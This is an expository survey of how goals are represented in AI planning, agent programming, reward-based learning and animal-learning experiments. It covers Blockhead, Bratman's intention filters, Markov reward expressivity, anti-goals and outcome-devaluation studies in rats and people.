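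Chapman then wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack of blocks it is shown, and he ran it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Its decision circuit has 152 components. Blockhead has a few visual markers that it can move around the scene. It marks the bottom block of the model stack, finds another block with the same label, moves anything on top of that block to the table, and puts the block in place. Then it moves its marker up one block and repeats, until the marker is over empty space. It doesn't have to distinguish between the many possible piles on top of a block it needs, because it clears them all the same way.

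I find this a convincing answer to the idea that a huge number of states requires a huge number of rules.

 

The 152 components don't include the visual system, which can find a block by its label and, in Chapman's program, read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. The circuit can only copy stacks. Blockhead can build a new word when shown a new model, so in a sense the desired outcome is represented, but on the table rather than inside Blockhead. Chapman conceded that Pengi, an earlier system of the same design, was specific to its domain, didn't improve with practice and couldn't recognize some kinds of new situation. He hoped that learning would help with all three.

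*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans on the grounds that storing reactions takes space but makes the average response faster. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from those that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. The second kind is much easier to defend, but the system needs another way to act when no stored result applies.

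A later theorem in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* shows that no method can produce complete universal plans for all planning problems if the plans must also be small and quick to consult, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Here "small" and "quick" mean that size and time grow only polynomially with the problem. Dropping either limit makes the task trivial, because an enormous table can supply each action at once, and a small program can act as a planner by running a full search before every step.

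How far a table shrinks depends on how much of the state affects the right action. The primate's 64 states reduce to four rules because being fed doesn't affect whether to drive off a predator, and being at a tree matters only when there are no apples to pick up. A table for chess would shrink much less because, as Ginsberg points out, shifting one piece by one square can make a very different move the right one.

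A well-known rule solves the Tower of Hanoi without describing the finished stack. With twenty discs there are 3²⁰ arrangements, but the rule moves the whole stack to another peg in the fewest possible moves. With the pegs arranged in a circle, it moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc, and repeats. It stops once all the discs are in one stack, because the smallest is then on top and no other disc can move. But the rule depends on starting with a complete stack, and from some other arrangements it moves the discs in a cycle forever.

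### Goals that trigger plans and goals that describe states

Programmers of software agents distinguish between procedural goals, which specify actions to carry out, and declarative goals, which describe a state to reach. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues also call them "goals-to-do" and "goals-to-be". In many agent systems, a procedural goal is simply an event that triggers a stored plan.

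*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a hungry cat that plans to reach food on a table by jumping onto a chair and then onto the table. Once the cat is on the chair, someone moves the chair too far from the table. The cat makes a new plan to go by way of a shelf, but finds food on the shelf and eats that instead. If the person had moved the food rather than the chair, the cat would have completed its first plan but found no food on the table.

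A system that only triggers plans cannot tell that the second case is a failure, because the plan finished as intended. Winikoff and colleagues therefore write a goal as Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), where *s* is the state to achieve, *P* is a set of stored plans, and *f* is a condition for giving up. If *s* or *f* is already true, the agent does nothing. Otherwise it runs a suitable plan from *P* and stops as soon as either becomes true. If the plan ends and both are still false, it tries again.

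So the cat can detect success separately from finishing its plan, which is why it stops at the shelf. It can also retry when a plan fails, and it won't set off if there is food beside it. The agent tests both *s* and *f* against its beliefs, so a cat that mistook a toy for food would stop too. Similarly, in the language de Boer and colleagues designed, an agent can't have a goal it believes is already achieved.

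These abilities require less than an outcome goal. The agent compares *s* with what it believes about the present, without needing to predict the effects of any action. The top rule of a teleo-reactive program works in much the same way. It stops the other rules when the goal is true and lets them start again when it isn't. In both cases, a programmer can supply the connection between the goal and the actions.

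An agent can use a description of its goal for more than testing whether it has succeeded. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, note that an agent could consist entirely of plans, with its goals existing only as a specification of what it should do. They argue that this is often too inflexible, because plans fail for reasons nobody foresaw. An agent that represents its goals explicitly can also take on new ones when its owner or another agent asks, suspend a goal when something more important comes up, and generate plans for it later.

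Descriptions of desired states also let an agent check whether its goals conflict. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of wanting to eat the food on the table and the food on the shelf at the same time. An agent with descriptions of both states can recognize the conflict before it acts and choose the more important goal. An agent with only a trigger for each plan may start both.

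## Goals that rule actions out inside a planning agent

Gates also matter in agents that have outcome goals. When someone decides to catch the nine o'clock train, she has to work out how to get to the station, and she can stop considering options that would make her miss the train.

The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around these two effects, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned it into a design for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They observed that AI planning had methods for finding actions that lead to a goal, such as means-ends analysis, while decision theory had methods for weighing alternatives but took the list of alternatives as given. An agent has to do both while the world changes, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that the facts it started from are out of date.

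### Intentions as problems and as filters

Suppose an agent plans to read a certain book today. The plan is incomplete because it leaves open how she will get the book. Her means-end reasoning therefore has a specific question to settle, such as whether to go to the library or to a bookshop. If she chooses the bookshop, she still has to choose a route and a way to pay. She never has to compare everything she could do that day.

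Her intentions also filter out options that are incompatible with them. An agent's plans should be consistent, which means roughly that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. If she plans to pay for the book in cash, she can't also plan to spend all her cash at lunch. If she has only planned to buy the book, she can still plan to spend all her cash at lunch, because she could pay for the book by card. A less detailed plan therefore rules out fewer options, which is one reason to leave the details until later.

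This filter works much like a gate. It blocks an option regardless of what the option would achieve, so it would rule out even an excellent lunch. But hunger's gate on tree-shaking acts directly on the primate's behaviour, whereas the filter keeps an option out of the agent's deliberation. The filter also comes from a plan she has adopted, and it disappears if she drops the plan.

### Rosie and the broken screen

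In the 1988 design, a means-end reasoner proposes ways of filling in the agent's existing plans. An opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the environment, and these may be unrelated to anything the agent already intends. Every option then goes through a compatibility filter, and those that pass go on to deliberation, which weighs competing options and produces new intentions. An option that fails the filter is normally dropped, but a filter override can send it to deliberation along with the intention it conflicts with.

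The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest it might check only whether an option would overlap in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. A filter this rough could let through some incompatible options and block some compatible ones.

Their worked example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The display on a terminal has stopped working. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, as tubes regularly do, and brings a new one, but arrives to find the contrast turned off. The opportunity analyser proposes turning the contrast up. This option conflicts with Rosie's intention to fix the display by replacing the tube, so it fails the compatibility filter. But it also triggers the override, so Rosie deliberates. Rosie keeps its intention to repair the terminal, drops its intention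 to replace the tube, and turns up the contrast.

An override that is easy to trigger can waste time. Suppose Rosie finds instead that the old tube can be repaired. After a complicated comparison of the two jobs, it decides that repairing the tube is slightly better. By then it could have fitted the new tube and moved on to its next task. If the old tube is likely to break down again soon, Rosie will deliberate and then replace it as planned.

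Suppose there is a spare tube of a slightly different kind at the site, and Rosie ignores it. If the tube Rosie brought is better, Rosie was right to ignore the spare. If the spare is slightly better, Rosie should have reconsidered if the comparison was easy, but not if it would have kept the robot from important work.

No design could avoid all of these mistakes. If an agent reopened a question only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well adopt the new option without deliberating. A designer can only choose which mistakes the agent makes less often. If tubes are expensive, for example, Rosie may be sensible to reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time.

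### When to reconsider

Bratman and colleagues didn't specify what should trigger the override. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani reviews later attempts to do so and proposes his own answer.

Several of these attempts used Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. In one version, the agent reconsiders its target if a new hole is worth more points by some margin. This check takes little computation because the agent can see the points, but the rule is specific to Tileworld. In another version, the agent reconsiders after a fixed number of steps, which is a poor guide to whether anything relevant has changed. In simulations, agents that reconsidered only after filling their current hole did better when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed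 very fast.

A more general rule would be to reconsider whenever a new option is sufficiently more desirable overall. Cariani objects that deliberation itself plausibly works by comparing how desirable options are, so the override would cost almost as much as the process it is supposed to replace. He suggests comparing options on individual factors that the agent already knows or can estimate at very little cost. If *dᵢ* measures one such factor, the agent reconsiders when, for at least one *i*,

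*dᵢ*(new option) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > *τᵢ*

where *τᵢ* is the threshold for that factor. For Rosie, one factor might be the cost of parts. Turning up the contrast requires no parts, so it easily beats a new tube on cost, and Rosie can reopen the question before working out which repair is better overall.

The new option and the current intention must also be possible answers to the same question. A new hole competes with the agent's current target because both are possible answers to "which hole should I fill?" If the agent has no intention that settles a question, there is nothing to override, and the agent leaves the question to ordinary deliberation.

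This rule will miss an option that is slightly better on every factor but reaches none of the thresholds. It will also prompt the agent to consider an option that is much better on one factor and terrible on all the others. Cariani accepts that an override can only imperfectly predict what deliberation would decide, because a perfect predictor would make deliberation unnecessary. It isn't yet clear whether his rule's mistakes are less harmful than those of the alternatives, and he thinks simulations should compare them.

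### Side constraints

Bratman's filter exists to save effort, and a good enough opportunity can override it. Other conditions exclude actions for moral reasons, however much good the actions would do. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called these "side constraints". He argued that people's rights limit what others may do to them, and that respect for rights is not a goal for everyone to maximize.

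Suppose someone could break her promise and thereby prevent five other people from breaking theirs. If promise-keeping is a goal to promote, she should break her promise, because one broken promise is better than five, but if it is a side constraint, she must keep it. *Nozick on rights*, lecture notes from Pomona College, illustrates the claim that we don't treat rights as goals with a more serious case, in which a sheriff can save ten innocent people by executing one.

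Giving broken promises more weight doesn't turn the goal of minimizing them into a constraint. If each broken promise counts for −*w*, breaking hers gives a total of −*w*, while keeping it gives −5*w* because five others are broken. The larger *w* is, the stronger the case for breaking hers. A side constraint removes the option of breaking her promise before she chooses among the rest according to her goals.

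The constraint against breaking promises also differs from the goal of breaking as few promises as possible oneself. According to *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of University of Virginia lecture slides, a constraint applies even if respecting it means the same person will violate it many times later. Someone with the goal of minimizing her own broken promises would break one today to avoid breaking five next year.

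Nozick's reasoning may explain why it can be rational to care about keeping promises but not about how many promises people break. As an article in Mises Wire outlines it, individuals are separate beings, so no larger entity benefits when some are sacrificed for others. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that this argument slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Rights might rule out some trade-offs without ruling out all of them. A constraint that could be overridden when enough was at stake would be more like Bratman's filter and override, although its purpose wouldn't be to save deliberation.

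### Policies that no reward can pick out

A designer can build a constraint into a score by penalizing the act itself. If an agent loses more by breaking its own promise than it could gain in any other way, it will keep the promise no matter what other people do. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize the total numerical reward it receives, can represent every rule of this kind with rewards and penalties.

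*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that Markov rewards can't express every task. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. In the paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and has to convey it through rewards. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy gives an action for every state. The reward expresses this kind of task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, all the acceptable policies must also earn the same amount.

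For example, Alice may want Bob to always move in the same direction on a grid. This makes four policies acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward can make all four score higher than every other policy.

This is easy to prove for a smaller case with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, A and B, where the action doesn't affect which state comes next. Alice accepts only the policies that take the same action in both states. (Abel and colleagues use the opposite condition, where the actions must differ.) Let *r*(1, A) be the reward for doing A in state 1, and so on. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits weighted less if future rewards are discounted. Since actions don't affect the transitions, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the same for every policy.

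| Action in states 1 and 2 | Acceptable? | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | yes | *m*₁ *r*(1, A) + *m*₂ *r*(2, A) |
| B, B | yes | *m*₁ *r*(1, B) + *m*₂ *r*(2, B) |
| A, B | no | *m*₁ *r*(1, A) + *m*₂ *r*(2, B) |
| B, A | no | *m*₁ *r*(1, B) + *m*₂ *r*(2, A) |

The total rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to the same four terms as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the sums are equal. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger. Therefore no Markov reward expresses the task.

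Alice's goal is difficult to express with a Markov reward because the reward gives each choice its own number, and she cares about whether two choices match. A rule such as "never do B in state 1" needs only a penalty on that choice, as long as Bob sometimes reaches state 1. If he never does, policies that differ only in that state will always earn the same reward.

Letting the actions affect the transitions doesn't help. In an appendix, Abel and colleagues point out that you can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without the total ever falling. Suppose BB (B in both states) earns more than AA. Then AA isn't optimal, so changing one of its actions must give a policy that earns at least as much. But that policy is AB or BA, which Alice rejects. The same applies if AA earns more than BB. If they tie for best, at least one of the mixed policies ties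 with them.

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These sets may not resemble tasks anyone would want done, but they show the problem isn't limited to a few contrived examples.

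Alice can do better with more than one reward. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several Markov rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies. In the small case, two are enough. The first gives a point for A in state 1 and a point for B in state 2, and the second gives a point for each of the opposite choices. Points are divided by the number of visits to the state, so each choice is worth one point in total. AA and BB then get one point on each reward, while AB gets two on the first and zero on the second, and BA gets the reverse. If Alice requires at least one point on each reward, only AA and BB pass. The two minimums act as constraints because extra points on one reward can't make up for a shortfall on the other.

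### Rewards that depend on history

Another solution is to let the reward depend on what happened earlier. Bob could get a point whenever the current action matches the one Bob last took in the other state. Once Bob has visited both states, AA and BB earn a point at every step, and AB and BA earn nothing.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general recipe. Let *u*(*h*) be the value of a history *h*. When a new experience *t* follows *h*, the reward is the change in value:

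*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h·t*) − *u*(*h*)

where *h·t* is the history *h* followed by *t*. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of the whole history minus the value at the start. Rewards of this kind can express any preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. The drawback is that calculating them generally requires a complete memory of the history, which may be more than an agent or its designer can store. Bob's task only requires remembering the last action in each state.

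A Markov reward is enough only if preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same experience to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1. An earlier experience can therefore weaken or remove a preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it. Alice's preference does reverse, since she prefers A in state 2 after A in state 1, but prefers B in state 2 after B in state 1.

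She could instead include Bob's last action in the state. A Markov reward would then be enough, but this changes the problem, because a policy now has to give an action for each combination of original state and last action.

These results concern what Alice can convey to Bob, but don't settle whether Bob represents any outcome. Alice would be satisfied with a table containing "A in state 1, A in state 2". Bowling and colleagues criticize defining goals in terms of behaviour for a similar reason. If the goal is just a policy, the agent only has to carry it out, and they think intelligence surely involves more computation than that. They define goals as preferences over histories, independently of the environment, so the agent must work out what to do.

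### The form of a goal and its meaning

Different representations can pick out the same behaviour. Abel and Ho compare this to the difference between syntax and semantics in language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards are part of the form of a goal, and on this account its meaning is the order in which it ranks policies. Some forms can express more than others. Abel and Ho list constrained goals, and goals with a strict order of priority, as more expressive than Markov rewards. (They restate the 2021 theorem as holding for every finite environment, which is too strong. With only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works.)

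Goals with similar meanings can also differ in how useful they are for planning. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". The second is easier to start planning from, because choosing one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. In Bratman's terms, "cook at home more" gives the agent a problem to solve by means-end reasoning, whereas "eat out less" mainly filters out options. The two goals aren't quite equivalent, though, since someone who skips dinner has eaten out less without cooking.

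### Avoiding an outcome and pursuing its absence

*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) argues that confusing these two forms can make a system do what it should avoid. The paper concerns Non-Axiomatic Logic, a logic for systems that have to reason with insufficient knowledge and resources. Programmers often write "avoid *G*" in this logic as the goal "not-*G*".

In Xu's example, a system can press a button, and a light is sometimes on. When the light is on, pressing leads to getting hurt 70% of the time. Across all cases, pressing is followed by not getting hurt 90% of the time. A sensible system that wanted to avoid getting hurt wouldn't press when the light was on, and would have no reason to press when it was off. But to a system whose goal is "not hurt", pressing looks like a good way to achieve that goal. It may press even when the light is on, because the 90% in favour of pressing outweighs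 the 70% against.

Xu solves this by representing what the system avoids as an "anti-goal". If an action leads to an anti-goal, the action becomes an anti-goal too, so the system doesn't press when the light is on. But the system gains no reason to take an action merely because the bad outcome doesn't follow it. It needs evidence that the action prevents the outcome, which requires comparing what happens with and without the action. For example, if a hot machine overheats when the fan is off but not when it is on, turning on the fan prevents overheating. The anti-goal "overheating" then gives the system a goal of turning on the fan.

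A small program gave the right answer in four test cases: press when pressing would bring food or prevent harm, and don't press when pressing would cause harm or prevent food from arriving. Xu built these cases to check the rules, so they provide little evidence about how the rules would work in a larger system.

The problem in the button example may come as much from a missing comparison as from the notation. If the system hardly ever gets hurt when it leaves the button alone, pressing doesn't help, even if 90% of presses are harmless. Even an agent with the goal "not hurt" would notice this if it compared the results of pressing and not pressing. Xu's rule for prevention includes this comparison.

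Xu also contrasts anti-goals with negative rewards. A standard reinforcement learner chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, so it picks the least bad action even when every total is negative. Xu's system does nothing by default and performs an action only when that action has enough positive support.

Like a gate, an anti-goal can block an action. But the system uses its action model to work out which actions to block, so correcting the model can lift the block.

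## Experiments on whether animals and people act on the value of an outcome

When a rat presses a lever that delivers food, experimenters have to infer from its behaviour whether it presses to get the food. They can't check directly whether the rat compares a desired state with the effects of its actions, as a programmer can with a program.

*GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) summarizes two criteria that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990. An animal meets the belief criterion if it shows that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion if it shows that it wants the outcome. *Instrumental Actions*, a set of course notes, quotes a later definition by Dickinson that combines the two. It defines an action as goal-directed if it results from representations of both the causal link between action and outcome and the outcome's current value.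 In this report's terms, the representation of the causal link is an entry in an action model.

Behaviour can look purposeful and still fail the belief criterion. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away from them twice as fast as they approached it, and came towards them if they retreated. The chicks kept running after the bowl. They presumably wanted the food, but their running didn't depend on whether it brought them closer to the bowl.

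### Making a reward unattractive

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, the rats earned 50 rewards for one press each, then 50 more at an average of nine presses each.

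Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When both groups went back to a lever that no longer produced anything, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. Later tests with food confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

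The control group had also learned to dislike a food it knew from training, so if the treatment had just made rats sluggish or averse to the box, both groups would have slowed down equally. The difference between them suggests that the rats had learned which food the lever produced. Some lever pressing continued after the devaluation, and Dickinson later speculated that it was habitual.

The test has to take place without food because a rat with only a stimulus-response habit would also press less if pressing produced food that disgusted it. The food would punish pressing even if the rat had not represented it beforehand. Without food, the rat can use only what it learned earlier.

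*Stimulus control of habits* shows how much this precaution matters. Rats had two levers, and the stimulus present determined which one was correct. After illness had put some of the rats off the sucrose pellets, they still pressed the correct lever more than the other one, and as often as rats that still liked the pellets. They pressed less only when pressing produced pellets. So the rats could choose the right action for each situation without taking the value of its outcome into account, much like a system with well-designed gates.

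### What extended training changes

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, with each press earning one reward. In the unrewarded test, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats with the shorter training. When pressing produced food again, the devalued rats in both groups pressed less than controls, so the longer-trained rats had acquired the aversion too.

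These rats differed in both how often they had pressed and how many rewards they had eaten. Adams separated the two in further experiments, which Nelson describes:

| Training | Approximate presses | Rewards | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One press per reward | 100 | 100 | yes |
| One press per reward | 500 | 500 | no |
| Mostly nine presses per reward, over 2 days | 500 | 100 | yes |
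| Mostly nine presses per reward, over 10 days | 500 | 100 | no |
| Mostly ten presses per reward | 550 | 100 | yes |
| Mostly ten presses per reward | 4,550 | 500 | no |
| Mostly ten presses per reward, plus free food | 550 | 100 earned, the rest free | no |

Rats that made 500 presses within two days were still sensitive to the food's value, so that many presses didn't necessarily produce a habit. The rats in the last row received as much food as those that earned 500 rewards, but most of it came while the levers were out of reach. They became insensitive to devaluation despite much less practice at pressing. Repetition therefore can't be the whole explanation for habits, although people often say it is.

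Whether rats act on the value of an outcome also depends on the rule connecting pressing to food. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio schedules, on which faster pressing earns food faster, with interval schedules, on which a press earns food only after some time has passed. Rats trained on ratio schedules pressed less after devaluation, while rats trained on interval schedules didn't. The difference remained even when the experimenters matched the two schedules on the chance that a press would earn food, or on the time between rewards.

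Extended training has not removed sensitivity to value in every experiment. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions with different rewards, and the actions remained sensitive to the rewards' value however much training the rats had. Dickinson and colleagues suggested that training with several actions and rewards keeps the rat aware of the connection between its actions and their rewards. Nelson's experiments fit this explanation. Habits developed as rats settled into a steady rate of pressing, and changing the schedule or the size of the reward could make well-practised rats sensitive to its value again.

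Extended training can affect the belief criterion too. In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets, then began delivering sucrose at random times. Both levers still earned pellets, but pressing one of them also delayed the sucrose. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less than the other. Rats that had earned 360 on each pressed both equally.

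When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic region of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats' pressing became sensitive to the reward's value again. Nelson takes this to mean that the connection between action and outcome survives extended training but no longer controls behaviour. If so, an animal that fails the devaluation test may still have an action model and a representation of the outcome.

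### How a thirsty rat learns what a drink is worth

A drive could influence an action by changing how much the animal values the action's outcome. Dickinson and Dawson tested this in the late 1980s, in experiments that Papineau describes. They trained rats that were hungry but not thirsty. Pressing a lever earned dry food pellets, and pulling a chain earned a sucrose solution. Both satisfied hunger, but only the solution could satisfy thirst.

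The experimenters then made the rats thirsty. The rats favoured the chain only if they had previously been able to drink the solution while thirsty. Drinking it in a place quite unlike the training box was enough.

If thirst directly raised the value of the solution, all the thirsty rats should have favoured the chain. The training had evidently taught them what the chain produced, because a drink elsewhere was enough to change which action they preferred. The rats that didn't favour the chain lacked experience of what the solution was worth when they were thirsty. Dickinson calls learning this value through experience "incentive learning". According to *Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture slides, he and Bernard Balleine concluded that hunger and other basic drives don't by themselves determine how much an animal values a goal.

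The result is also hard to explain by a gate, learned during training, that permits chain-pulling when the rat is thirsty. The rats had never received a drink for pulling the chain while thirsty, so no reward could have connected thirst with pulling.

A different reading is that thirst directly sets a broad goal, relieving thirst, and the rat doesn't yet know that this solution relieves it. Drinking the solution would then teach the rat that it does, rather than give the solution a new value. The rat would be acting on a represented outcome under either reading, but the experiment doesn't show whether that outcome is the solution or the relief.

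In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose in a single session. They made some of the rats ill with an injection of lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and injected the others after a delay long enough to prevent an aversion. They then let the rats drink either sucrose or water, and later tested how much they pressed the lever without reward. Only the rats that had been injected immediately and had then drunk sucrose again pressed less. Illness therefore reduced pressing only if the rats had since discovered that the sucrose was now unpleasant.

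### Actions that a drive changes directly

By contrast, Robert Rescorla found in the early 1990s that rats didn't need to taste a reward again after an illness to work less for it. His rats had learned to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another. After they ate one of the rewards and became ill once, they performed the action that had earned it less often.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) explains the disagreement by how close each action was to the reward. In Balleine and Dickinson's apparatus, a rat that had pressed the lever still had to push a panel to reach the sucrose. Illness reduced panel-pushing directly, but it reduced lever-pressing only after the rat had tasted the sucrose again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing or pulling came right before the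 reward.

In one experiment, 16 thirsty rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for water. In one later session, the reward was sucrose instead. Half the rats were injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, immediately after that session, and the other half six hours later. The next day, when neither action was rewarded, the rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others did. The two groups did not differ in how often they performed the first action.

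In their second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the earlier action but had no further effect on the later one, which was nearer the reward. Balleine and colleagues attribute the direct effect on the later action to a Pavlovian process, in which events associated with a reward influence behaviour by themselves. The earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned from experience.

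Balleine had found the same pattern in 1995 when he fed hungry rats their ordinary food until they were full. The rats immediately performed the action nearer the reward less often, but they cut back on the earlier action only after eating the reward while full. So hunger may act directly on some behaviours, as a gate would, while others in the same sequence depend on the outcome's learned value. In principle, a rat could therefore press a lever for sucrose and then not collect it.

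Sara Shettleworth's work on golden hamsters in the 1970s also suggests that hunger acts on particular behaviours. Hungry hamsters that were expecting food did more digging, rearing and scrabbling at the walls, but not more face-washing or scratching. Food rewards were also much more effective at increasing the first three behaviours than the other two.

A hamster that wanted food and knew that washing its face would produce some should wash its face. The hamsters may not have learned that connection, or they may have learned it but hunger still suppressed washing. In the second case, a hamster could have the goal of getting food and also a mechanism that blocked the washing needed to get it.

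### Papineau's alternative

On Papineau's reading, Dickinson thinks the thirsty rats combine two sentence-like pieces of information: pulling the chain produces the solution, and the solution quenches thirst. Papineau agrees that the rats make this inference but thinks linked dispositions could carry it out.

As with the primate that comes to want apples to hand, his explanation relies on an acquired desire. During the original training, the solution regularly came before relief from hunger, so the rats came to want the solution itself, a process called secondary reinforcement. Getting it then acted as a reward, which made them disposed to pull the chain whenever they had this desire. Later, drinking the solution while thirsty connected thirst with the same desire, so thirst then aroused the desire, which triggered chain-pulling.

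Papineau's explanation extends fairly easily to the illness experiments. If tasting sucrose after an illness weakens the rat's desire for it, that desire no longer triggers the disposition to press the lever. The rat has to taste the sucrose again because tasting it is what changes the desire. Adams and Dickinson's control rats would have lost their desire for the free food, which had never been connected with pressing. To explain overtrained rats, Papineau would need to add a habit that operates without the desire, but Dickinson also explains their behaviour with a separate habit process.

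The explanation needs a way to connect each desire with the right action. The rats were hungry throughout training and may have wanted both foods at once. If each reward strengthened the connection between the latest action and every active desire, the desire for solution would come to trigger lever-pressing as well as chain-pulling, and thirst would give the rats no reason to prefer the chain. Papineau assumes that satisfying a desire makes an animal more disposed, when it has that desire again, to repeat the action that satisfied it. That may be right, but then the learning process has to keep track of which desire the action satisfied.

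If this explanation is correct, the rat has only part of an outcome goal. It desires one specific outcome, the solution, and that desire prompts the action that used to produce it. But the rat doesn't predict the result of pulling the chain or compare that result with anything.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training rats with outcomes they don't care about. Suppose pulling the chain sounds a tone and pressing the lever turns on a light. The experimenter then pairs the tone with food in another box. A rat that had stored "the chain produces the tone" could now pull the chain to get the tone. On Papineau's account, nothing would have connected a desire for the tone with pulling, because the tone wasn't a reward during training. The experimenter would have to check that the rats didn't find the tone mildly rewarding from the start.

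Learning by watching raises a similar problem for linked dispositions, because the observer neither performs the action nor receives the reward. Papineau discusses an experiment in which Akins and Zentall let Japanese quails watch another quail peck at a treadle or step on it. The observers copied the action only if they had seen the other bird get food.

This suggests that the observers had learned something about the outcome, but Dorrance and Zentall found that they also had to be hungry while they watched. Being hungry later, when they could use the treadle themselves, wasn't enough. A quail that had learned that pecking produces food should have been able to use that knowledge once it became hungry. Papineau suggests that a hungry observer feels a faint version of the other bird's satisfaction, which rewards its own tendency to copy. He also allows for a simpler explanation, that quails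 pay little attention to feeding when they aren't hungry.

### How people retrieve actions through their effects

Experiments with people often use effects that nobody particularly wants. Elsner and Hommel asked people to press two keys, each of which produced a different tone. Later, people had to press a key in response to each tone, and they were faster when the correct key was the one that had produced that tone. They had apparently connected the keypresses with the tones, although the tones weren't rewards.

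The ideomotor explanation for this is that people select an action by thinking of its perceptible effects. As someone moves, the brain links each movement with what the person sees, hears or feels as a result. These links work in both directions, so the idea of an effect can later activate the movement that produces it.

If this is right, an effect should influence an action before the effect occurs. Walter and Rieger (2012), in *Similar Mechanisms of Movement Control in Target- and Effect-Directed Actions*, describe an experiment by Wilfried Kunde that tested this. People responded faster when pressing a left-hand key produced a flash on the left of a screen than when it produced one on the right. The flash came after the key press, so only an expectation of it could have changed their speed.

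In their own experiment, Walter and Rieger timed twenty people moving a pen back and forth, either between boxes that were always visible on a screen or to make such boxes appear. People take longer to reach a narrow target than a wide one, and the same equation relating difficulty to movement time fit both tasks equally well. People seem to be able to use a box's position and width to guide their movement even before the box appears. Making the boxes appear took longer, though, perhaps because people had to remember where the boxes should be.

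Further evidence comes from brain imaging, which shows that areas that respond to faces or houses become active before a movement that produces a picture of a face or a house. Hommel points out that this activity might be a by-product that doesn't help cause the movement. The differences in response time are harder to dismiss because they show that the expected effect changes the action, though mainly its speed.

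None of these experiments show that people choose an action because they value its outcome. In *Adaptive control of human action*, Marien, Aarts and Custers (2013) argue that ideomotor theory also needs an account of value. In a study they describe, people started squeezing a handgrip sooner when the idea of physical exertion had been brought to mind, but they put in more effort only if positive words had accompanied that idea.

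In another experiment by Marien and colleagues, a written word such as "scissors" appeared either before or after people pressed a key, while they heard a positive or neutral word. Later, people could move the written word towards themselves by pressing keys repeatedly. They did this faster only if the written word had appeared after their action and with a positive spoken word. This resembles the belief and desire criteria, because behaviour changed only when the written word both seemed connected to the person's own action and had a positive value. But it isn't a devaluation test, because the value didn't change after training.

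### Trying to produce human habits

Devaluation experiments with people have given results similar to those with moderately trained rats. In 2007, Valentin, Dickinson and O'Doherty trained people to press buttons for different soft drinks, then let them drink their fill of one. In a test without any drinks, people pressed less for that drink than for the other.

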